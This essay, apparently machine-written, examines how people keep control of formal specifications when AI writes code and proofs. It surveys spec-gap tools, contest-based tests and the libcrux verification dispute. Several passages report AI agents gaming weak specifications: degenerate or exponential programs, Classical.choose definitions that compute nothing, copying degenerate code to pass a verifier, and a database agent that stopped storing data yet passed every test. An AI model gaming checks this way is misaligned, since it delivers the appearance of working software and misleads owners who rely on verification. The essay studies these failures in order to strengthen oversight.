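*P³* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents that plan a program and its proof together, reports that the specifications in two Lean benchmarks did not limit running time. Agents could therefore satisfy them with programs whose running time grew exponentially with input size.

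An agent can also turn the specification into the program. In Lean, it can prove that a value with the required property exists and then use the function `Classical.choose` to define its answer as "such a value". The proof of correctness is then very short, but the definition contains no method for computing the answer. Li and colleagues told their agents not to do this when the task called for a computed value.

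Each task also came with an instruction in ordinary language that stated the expected method or running time. A solution counted only if Lean accepted the proof and the program followed the instruction. In one task, finding a byte in a block of data, an agent that wrote its program before planning the proof chose a search with no upper limit and failed to follow the instruction. In the agents' workflow, an AI reads the finished code and judges whether it complies. This is a reasonable way to catch absurdly slow programs, but it moves part of the specification back into prose, where Lean can't check it. An owner who needs a firm limit would have to state it formally and have the agent prove that the program meets it.

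### FAST and the gaps in two verified systems

Researchers were automating the search for gaps in specifications before AI could write most of the proofs. *Finding Specification Blind Spots via Fuzz Testing*, by Ji and Xu, describes a tool called FAST, which is also the main part of Ji's master's thesis, *Finding False Assurance in Formal Verification of Software Systems* (2023). FAST makes small changes to a verified program, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, and checks each variant against the unchanged specification. If a variant still verifies, the specification may have a gap.

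FAST then uses the program's existing tests to judge whether the gap is a mistake. If the variant fails a test, the test checks a requirement that the specification lacks. If it passes and the tests cover the changed behaviour, FAST treats the gap as deliberate. If no test covers the change, a person has to decide.

Ji and Xu applied FAST to the Diem Payment Network, a set of programs for digital-currency payments, and to s2n, Amazon's implementation of the protocol behind secure web connections.

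| | Diem | s2n |
|---|---|---|
| Places where FAST could change the code | 404 | 6,772 |
| Variants that still verified | 16 | 348 |
| Variants examined by hand | 16 | 22 |
| Confirmed gaps | 13 | 21 |
| Cases that the tests settled automatically | 10 | 16 |

One Diem variant added 0 instead of 1 to an account's sequence number after a transaction. The number has to rise with each transaction, or an attacker could resubmit an old one and have it accepted. The specification did not require the increase, but a test caught the change. In s2n, one variant reversed a pointer check, so the program would crash if it reached that line. This variant passed both the verifier and the tests, so only a person could recognise the gap.

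In both projects, a dedicated team of formal-methods experts wrote the specification and other people wrote the code, so separate authorship did not prevent these omissions.

Trying every change was practical for Diem but not for s2n, so for s2n FAST kept the variants that came closest to passing verification and changed them further, running for 72 hours. Almost all the variants that passed contained only one change. A few needed two, and Ji and Xu found that these usually revealed more interesting gaps.

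FAST can still miss gaps that appear only when somebody writes a substantially different program. A changed program may also fail verification because its loop invariants no longer fit, even though it meets the specification. An AI that can write new invariants for the changed program reduces this second limitation.

Sorting through the variants can take a lot of time. In *MutDafny* (2025), which applied the same idea to Dafny programs, the researchers examined 284 surviving variants by hand. They found that 77 pointed to weak specifications and 157 behaved exactly like the original program, and they could not classify the other 50. DafnyCert avoids wasting the owner's time on equivalent programs by running the variants to find one that gives a different answer.

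### Counterexamples from programming contests

Programming contests provide many wrong programs that people have already found. On the contest site Codeforces, a competitor can "hack" another's program by submitting an input designed to break it. The site then checks whether the input is valid and whether the program's output is correct.

Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, used these hacks to test specifications that AI agents had written in Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, for 581 contest problems. A good specification had to accept valid inputs and correct outputs, and reject invalid inputs and wrong outputs. The problems averaged 55 wrong outputs each, mostly from hacks. The researchers extended Verus to turn a specification into a runnable check when the verifier couldn't settle a case by proof.

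The last column of the table shows how many specifications would have passed if the researchers had tested only valid inputs and correct outputs.

| Model | Passed all tests | Passed tests of valid cases only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 57.8% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 58.7% |

Almost a fifth of GPT-5.3 Codex's specifications looked right until the tests included cases the specifications should have rejected. The agents had seen three valid examples for each problem and no invalid ones, which may have made this kind of mistake more likely.

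GPT-5.3 Codex could often solve problems that it had specified incorrectly. Agarwal and colleagues had results for 187 such problems where each input had only one right answer, and the model wrote a correct Python program for 153 of them. A model's ability to write a correct program is therefore a poor guide to its ability to specify the problem correctly.

These models are no longer the strongest, so the exact rates are probably out of date. The method also tests a specification only against mistakes that competitors have already made, so a specification can pass every hack and still accept other mistakes.

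### Who decides that a program is wrong

A person or tool other than the verifier has to judge whether a program defeats the specification's purpose. FAST uses the project's tests for this, and Verus-SpecGym uses Codeforces. Ma and colleagues had AI auditors try to build incorrect programs that verified against their specifications of Python issues, and could also draw on the known fix and the hidden tests to judge the results.

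A new program has no known fix and may have few tests, so the owner has to judge whether its behavior is acceptable. The question can usually be put in ordinary language, such as whether Cleo's money may go to Dan when Ana sends 30 to Ben. A bank manager can answer that without reading Dafny. Some cases are harder because the owner may not have decided what should happen, for example when a customer tries to send money to herself.

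The searcher shouldn't decide whether a gap in the specification is a mistake. A searcher who earns credit for every gap has a reason to call one a mistake even when the owner left it on purpose, and the owner might then add a requirement that rules out good programs. The proof engineer has the opposite incentive, because extra requirements usually mean more work. After changing the specification, the owner should check that it rejects the wrong program and still accepts a good one.

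### What an unsuccessful search shows

When a search finds no wrong program, the specification may be sound or the search may have been poor. To measure how often language models miss a known gap, Agrawal (2026), in *When Correctness Feedback Erases Evidence*, removed a requirement from the Verus specifications of 12 contest problems. Four models then looked for programs that would verify but give wrong answers. There were 144 searches per method, each with three attempts.

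| How the model made its three attempts | Searches that found a confirmed wrong program |
|---|---|
| Independently, with no feedback | 59.0% |
| By revising the last attempt, with the feedback left blank | 49.3% |
| By revising the last attempt, with compiler, verifier and test results | 27.1% |
| By revising the last attempt after assessing it | 23.6% |

Feedback cut the success rate by more than half, probably because models normally respond to a failed test by correcting their program, whereas here a failed test was a sign of success. Although the models were still prompted to write a wrong program, they may have drifted back towards the right answer. Formatting errors were also more common with feedback, but the success rate was still 27 percentage points lower after Agrawal repaired them where possible. In smaller experiments with Dafny and Lean, feedback did slightly better, so the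 drop may be specific to this set-up.

Even the best method missed the gap in 41 per cent of searches. If half of an owner's specifications have a gap of this kind, one unsuccessful search by the best method lowers the probability of a gap from 50 to about 29 per cent, and an unsuccessful search with full feedback lowers it only to about 42 per cent. More searches would lower it further, though by less than if their failures were independent.

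An owner can estimate a searcher's skill in the same way, by removing a requirement from a specification known to be good and seeing whether the searcher notices. The estimate may be too favourable, because a deliberate removal can be easier to notice than the subtle omissions people are more likely to make. In seven of Agrawal's 12 problems, for example, he had removed everything that constrained the output, so a program that returned a constant could satisfy the specification.

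Wrong programs found by the search helped repair the specifications. When Claude Sonnet 5 wrote programs for 16 weakened specifications, 42 of its 48 attempts passed the verifier, but only 14 met the original specification. Agrawal then had a model strengthen each specification using a wrong program from a search without feedback. With the repaired specifications, 39 of 48 attempts succeeded, compared with 44 when Claude had the original ones.

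### Whether the code's author can do the searching

The owner can check a wrong program no matter who found it, so the model that wrote the code can usefully help search for them. If it finds none, that is much less reassuring, because it may benefit from leaving a gap in the specification, and it may have misunderstood the request in the same way when writing the code.

When Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3 Codex to judge 191 of its own specifications that their tests had shown to be wrong, it approved 49. This result is about specifications, not programs, but it suggests that a model can easily miss its own mistakes even when it reviews its work honestly.

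As with other reviews, it is better to use a different model for the main search and to ask it explicitly for wrong programs that satisfy the specification. The prompt in *VeriScale* (2026), for example, tells the model to act as a "lazy" hacker who writes degenerate code to exploit a flawed postcondition. If only one model is available, a fresh session that has not been trying to make the program correct is probably safer, given Agrawal's results with Verus.

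The search should also come before the coding. A coding model could copy a degenerate implementation to pass the verifier without doing the job, so the owner should fix the specification before the model sees either that implementation or the version of the specification that allows it.

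## The human work that remains

A search can show a bank that its specification lets Cleo's money go to Dan, but somebody still has to decide whether that is acceptable. Making such decisions is one of a specification owner's five jobs. An AI can help with all five, but if it does too much, the owner has authority in name only.

| Job | What an AI can do | When the separation exists in name only |
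|---|---|---|
| Deciding what is wanted | Suggest requirements and unusual cases | The AI picks the requirements |
| Stating it formally | Write the whole text | Nobody on the owner's side knows what the text requires |
| Checking the statement and its definitions | Look for counterexamples and conflicts | The AI that wrote the text decides which findings matter |
| Settling ambiguities | List the possible readings | The AI chooses a reading without telling anyone |
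| Approving changes | Explain what a change would do | The AI can put the change into force |

Writing the formal text is the easiest job to delegate, because other people and tools can check the result. People are most likely to hand over the settling of ambiguities without noticing. Suppose a bank limits each customer to transfers of 1,000 "a day", and a customer sends 900 at 11 p.m. and another 900 at 1 a.m. Both transfers go through if "a day" means a calendar day, but the bank must refuse the second if it means any period of 24 hours. A formal rule has to adopt one reading, so an AI that translates the sentence without asking which one the bank intends is choosing the bank's policy.

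### Authorship, informed approval and sign-off

The author of a specification decides on each condition and how to express it. Someone who gives informed approval may not have written any of the text, but understands it well enough to predict what it requires in a new case and to identify what it leaves open. A formal sign-off records only that someone accepted the specification.

A simple test using the daily limit is to ask the owner whether the 1 a.m. transfer should go through, and then whether the specification allows it. An owner who can answer only the first question knows the bank's policy but not its specification, so their signature is only a formal approval.

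A sign-off establishes who is answerable if something goes wrong, but it does little to stop an AI from weakening the specification, because an owner who signs without checking will also sign a weakened version. Writing a specification doesn't guarantee understanding it either, as the faulty human-written references in CLEVER show. An owner who carefully reads a good draft may have more control than one who writes the specification in a language they barely know.

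### When an AI drafts and a person approves

People and models tend to fail at different parts of writing a specification, which is a good reason to let the AI draft it. In CLEVER, people mostly made mistakes in Lean's notation, while Claude mostly got the meaning wrong. A bank manager who leaves the notation to Claude can concentrate on the meaning, and can get a new draft in minutes when a requirement changes.

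The manager then has to notice Claude's mistakes. Participants in Siu and colleagues' study tended to approve, and a missing condition is even harder to notice than a wrong one.

The March 2026 essay *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* describes what happens when the person approving the draft is a beginner. One project used an AI to write a model in Alloy, a language for describing and checking designs. The model let a node import a snapshot of data if the snapshot was signed or the policy permitted unsigned ones. One check was that a node couldn't import an unsigned snapshot under a policy that forbade them. This only restated the definition, so the check could never find a problem with the design. The file also lacked a line it needed to compile, which means nobody had run it.

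The essay reports such empty properties in almost every AI-written specification, but it also describes a much better one, which required every read from a storage system to return data at least as recent as the latest earlier write. The engineer behind it was probably already an expert, and the system had a complete specification in another language. These are individual cases, and the essay warns that newer models might soon make them obsolete. They suggest that AI drafting helps experts more than it helps the beginners who need it most.

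The value of an approval depends on the share of faults the reviewer notices. In Ma and colleagues' study, auditors rejected 44 per cent of the specifications that an AI had written without access to the fix or the tests. If 44 of every 100 drafts are faulty, a reviewer who notices half of the faulty drafts approves the other 22, and one who notices a tenth approves about 40. An owner can measure a reviewer's detection rate in the same way as a searcher's, by deliberately removing conditions from specifications and checking how often the reviewer notices.

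Owners can also list their main requirements and a few awkward cases in ordinary language before they see the draft. Comparing the draft with this list makes a missing condition easier to notice. This takes far less time than writing the formal text, and the owner still decides what is wanted.

### The disagreement over where the difficulty lies

Kleppmann based his December 2025 prediction on cost. For most systems, bugs cost less than the proofs that would remove them, so few companies use proofs. If AI made proofs cheap, verification would spread to ordinary software. Kleppmann also expected AI to help translate between ordinary and formal language, and he thought the risk that subtleties might get lost was manageable. He suspected that culture would soon limit the spread of verification more than technology would.

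The prediction about adoption has held up well. Keles (2026) writes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that AI has made verification mainstream within a year. But hearing that somebody has "formally verified" a system doesn't give Keles much confidence in it. People still need to review the definitions, the models and the provers, though not the proofs. Keles would therefore drop the phrase "formally verified software" and have people state which properties of a program they have verified.

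When proofs took years, readers could assume that researchers had not chosen a trivial property to prove. Peer review and other people's use of the verified systems supported that assumption. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the volume of software by ten and the volume of "formally verified" software by a thousand, far more than the old ways of checking can handle.

Tolmach and Klaus, of the company Runtime Verification, also think the difficulty has moved to specifications and models. Their example is a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Before anyone can prove it correct, somebody has to decide whether "correct" means keeping items in order, never corrupting memory or never getting stuck. They also have to decide whether to account for the computer running out of memory, and which steps other parts of the program can interrupt.

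Working unaided, one AI agent got 89.5 per cent of its translations of graduate-level mathematics to compile in Lean, but only 60.5 per cent were faithful to the original. In a test of modelling real distributed systems, leading models, also unaided, scored close to 100 per cent on syntax but about 46 per cent on agreement with the actual code.

The company's practical experience is similar. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes work on eight pieces of cryptographic software written in Rust. An AI prover, Aleph, proved two theorems that had been left without proofs. People still designed the specifications, found the loop invariants and chose the mathematical abstractions. Two theorems are little evidence about what AI provers can do, and later systems, such as those in the Anthropic and DeepMind projects, have done much more.

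The two theorems also show why the choice of property matters. They concern a function that decides how far to shrink a problem in each round of a protocol. One puts an upper limit on the function's result, and the other prevents it from overshooting the final size. A function that always returned zero would satisfy both, but the problem would never shrink. Klaus and colleagues describe the two limits only as necessary for the protocol to be sound.

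Kleppmann agrees that the challenge will move to the specification, so the disagreement is mostly about how much work is left there. In seL4, the proofs took about 60 times as much work as the abstract specification. If the proofs had taken no work, the combined work would have fallen by a factor of up to 61, leaving only the specification. Kleppmann is right that this would be enormous progress, and Tolmach and Klaus are right that the specification work would remain.

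The translation risk appears manageable when someone who understands both the subject and the formal language reads the result, but the evidence doesn't support leaving the translation to an AI alone.

### De Millo, Lipton and Perlis after nearly fifty years

Part of this disagreement dates from the 1970s. DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that program verification was bound to fail in its main purpose. In their view, mathematicians come to believe a theorem because other mathematicians read, criticise and use it, and nobody would do that with the long, dull proof of a program. An early version of the paper opens with the logician J. Barkley Rosser asking how anyone could show that a precise definition matches a vague intuition, a question that every specification owner also faces.

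In *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, Gavran (2026) revisits these objections. He accepts that turning informal requirements into a formal specification is an unverified step that can lose information. He also accepts that many real systems are too messy to specify in full, and that reliability depends on much besides proof, including peer review and several layers of defence. But fully automatic verification, which seemed out of reach in 1979, is quickly getting closer.

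Gavran rejects the objection that a specification has no independent value if it keeps changing along with the program. He replies that people decide which of the two to change when they conflict. This depends on people making the decision, so the objection applies again if an AI may resolve the conflict by editing whichever text is easier to change.

Two of the original authors, DeMillo and Lipton, have not changed their minds. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), they respond to OpenAI's release in October of 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts on 372 open problems. They argue that so many unexamined manuscripts will exhaust the limited supply of human attention. This is a weak objection to machine-checked proofs of programs, because a verifier can check millions of lines that nobody reads. It applies much more strongly to machine-written specifications, since no verifier can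 replace a reader who knows what was wanted.

### The libcrux dispute

A 2026 dispute over libcrux, a cryptographic library written in Rust and maintained by the company Cryspen, shows how much the label "verified" can differ from what has been proved. The *libcrux* documentation describes a mix of verified code from an older project, HACL*, and newer Rust code that Cryspen verifies directly. The proofs concern run-time safety and functional correctness, meaning that the code computes the right result. The documentation also warns that the library is still in pre-release.

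In November 2025, the engineer Filippo Valsorda reported that Cryspen's libcrux library produced different keys from the same starting value on different computers. On machines without a certain processor instruction, libcrux used an unverified substitute that was wrong. In February 2026, *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography*, by the cryptographic software auditor Symbolic Software, reported further faults in libcrux and related Cryspen libraries. Symbolic Software accused Cryspen of using "formally verified" as a marketing term.

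Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied a week after that report in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). He wrote that the guarantees cover only the verified modules, and that developers must review and test everything else. He took responsibility for the faulty substitute. He also wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code, and invited people to look for one.

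Symbolic Software answered the same day with *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026), which refers to Cryspen as CE Labs and reports two errors in a formal specification and a false statement in a proof. The table gives examples from the whole dispute.

| Where the fault was | What was wrong |
|---|---|
| Unverified substitute for a processor instruction | The same starting value could give different keys on different machines |
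| Unverified message counter | It restarted after about 4.3 billion messages and reused values that must be unique |
| Unverified wrapper around verified decryption code | One malformed message could crash the program |
| Specification of ML-KEM decompression | The formula rounded incorrectly |
| Specification of ML-KEM encryption | It left out a conversion that the code performed |
| Proof about ML-KEM data | It stated that 12-bit numbers fit in one bit |

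The decompression error was a rounding mistake. ML-KEM, the key-exchange scheme, compresses numbers to *d* bits and later decompresses them. The published standard decompresses a number *y* to 3329 × *y* / 2^*d*, rounded to the nearest whole number. The usual way to round a division is to add half the divisor before dividing and drop the remainder, so the specification should have added half of 2^*d*. It added 1,664 instead, which is the right number for compression, where the divisor is 3,329. With *d* = 1, the specification decompressed 0 to 832 instead of 0, and 1 to 2,496 instead of 1,665.

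The specification was plainly wrong, and the Rust code was right. Symbolic Software slightly overstates the difference by writing that the two formulas disagree on every input, since both expand 0 to 0 when *d* is 11.

A real attempt to prove that the code met this specification would have failed and revealed the error. According to Symbolic Software, the project's build settings made the proof checker accept the relevant proofs without checking them, while the status page listed the same modules as fully verified. Both specification errors had been in the file since its first version in August 2024.

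Bhargavan's statement about bugs in the verified code is still partly right. The Rust code was correct in both cases of specification error. But if Symbolic Software is right about the build settings, nobody had proved that this code met the standard, which is what a user would take "verified" to mean. Bhargavan also wrote that every change must pass verification of all the code before Cryspen accepts it, but Symbolic Software found that the build skipped slow modules by default and that no automatic process ever switched them on.

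Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software later gave a fuller count in *Verification Theatre* (2026), which describes thirteen vulnerabilities, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. One of the nine caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but reports that the two projects differed in how well they documented the limits of their proofs and whether they ran the proofs automatically.

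Symbolic Software also accuses Cryspen of blocking its account, closing its proposed fixes and then adopting them. Bhargavan doesn't address this directly in the reply, but asks reviewers to work constructively with the company. In its *Security Policy*, Cryspen now promises to publish an advisory for every release that fixes a bug, starting in February 2026.

A "yes" on a status page is a sign-off, but informed approval of the decompression formula would have required someone to compare it with the standard or try it on zero. An outside reader with the published standard and no stake in the proof found the error, which supports separating work on the specification from work on the proof. Even so, a separate owner of the specification would have needed to run the proofs as well as read the specification.

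### Asking the owner better questions

Several proposals try to use limited human attention more efficiently. Galois' *Generative AI for Specifications* sketches a tool for specification elicitation, which means drawing out requirements that people haven't fully stated. The designer supplies documents, code and a rough draft, and a model proposes several candidate specifications. A separate component checks whether they are consistent. The tool then asks the designer to choose between candidates or answer questions in ordinary language.

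For the daily transfer limit, the model might write one rule for calendar days and another for 24-hour periods. A solver could find a case where the rules disagree, such as transfers at 11 p.m. and 1 a.m., and the tool could show it to the owner. Without reading either formula, the owner then decides whether the later transfer should go through.

Galois published its sketch when GPT-4 was a leading model, and gave no measurements. The nearest measured result is from Vatsa and colleagues' user study, in which precise summaries made people much more accurate at reviewing policy changes. That study tested whether people understood existing rules, not whether they remembered requirements nobody had written down.

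Elicitation is most likely to fail on unwritten requirements. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, recalls a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the change passed every test. Few people would think to write down that a database must store data. A tool that compares candidate specifications would flag this requirement only if at least one candidate included it.

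Some specification languages let people try out a specification before any program exists. Gavran gives the example of Quint, in which an author can explore unusual cases interactively. Similarly, FRET's developers noticed in a simulator that their autopilot requirement was wrong.

### Specifying only the critical parts

A team can also fully specify only the most important code and leave the rest to ordinary testing. A shop might specify the code that handles card numbers and let the AI choose the page layout. Keles makes a similar distinction, comparing a database to a car's engine, which has a clear job and a simple interface, and a user interface to the car's seat, which has no single definition of correctness because it depends on taste.

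Bhargavan reports that HACL* has about 135,000 lines of C and assembly code generated from verified sources, plus 1,800 lines of unverified C that connect it to different platforms. In nine years, the team twice found mistakes in the specifications, but users more commonly found bugs in the connecting code. Reviewers who know this can concentrate on the connecting code, which is little more than 1 per cent of the total.

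The libcrux faults show how unverified code can undermine verified code. An encryption routine with a perfect proof gives no protection if an unverified counter makes it reuse a value that must be unique. The critical part therefore has to include any surrounding code that could defeat the routine's protection.

### Reusing published definitions

Owners can save more effort by sharing specifications. For one of their harder targets, Klaus and colleagues proved that the Rust code gave the same result as a definition in ArkLib, a public library of formal definitions for cryptographic protocols. Many projects can use such a definition, so when people check it, all of those projects benefit, though any mistake they miss also affects them all.

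For simpler targets, Klaus and colleagues wrote the specifications by hand to mirror what the Rust code computed. This is quicker, but a specification written that way can repeat the code's mistakes, as Wang and colleagues' experiments showed. A definition from outside the project guards better against that error.

Someone still has to translate a published prose standard into a formal specification. The ML-KEM standard gave the correct decompression rule, but the formal version was wrong. Under Philipp's proposal, standards bodies would do this translation themselves, and would need to do it only once.

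### If specifications grow as fast as the code

Even good tools and shared definitions may not be enough if every new function needs a new specification. CLEVER's reviewers took about 15 minutes for each short exercise. At that pace, reviewing specifications for the 171 functions that the AWS team verified would take about 43 hours. If an AI wrote ten times as many functions, one person would need almost eleven working weeks to review the specifications. CLEVER's reviewers also missed many faults at that pace.

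A team that can't spend the extra weeks may read each specification less carefully or have another AI read it, and both weaken the owner's control.

Ideally, the part that people must read does not grow with the code. Some properties stay short however large the program becomes. Lorica describes lean-zip, a compression program written in Lean, with a proof that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original. That requirement fits on one line and would not get longer if an AI rewrote the program to run faster. It is incomplete, though, because a program that returned its input unchanged would also satisfy it.

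As with stepwise refinement, the owner can also concentrate on the top-level specification and skip the internal ones, if the top level covers everything that matters and the AI proves that the whole program meets it. Projects can share models of the machine too. Keles points out that proofs about compiled programs can all rely on one model of the processor, whereas proofs about source code need a separate model for each programming language.

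These savings are greatest when a program's external behavior stays simple while its implementation grows. They are much smaller for a bank that keeps adding products, because each product brings new promises to customers, and those promises can conflict with one another or with earlier ones. The bank can still refuse to run new code until someone who understands its specification has approved it. But an AI may then finish a product in an afternoon that waits two weeks for approval, and managers will be under pressure to let people sign off on specifications they haven't properly read.
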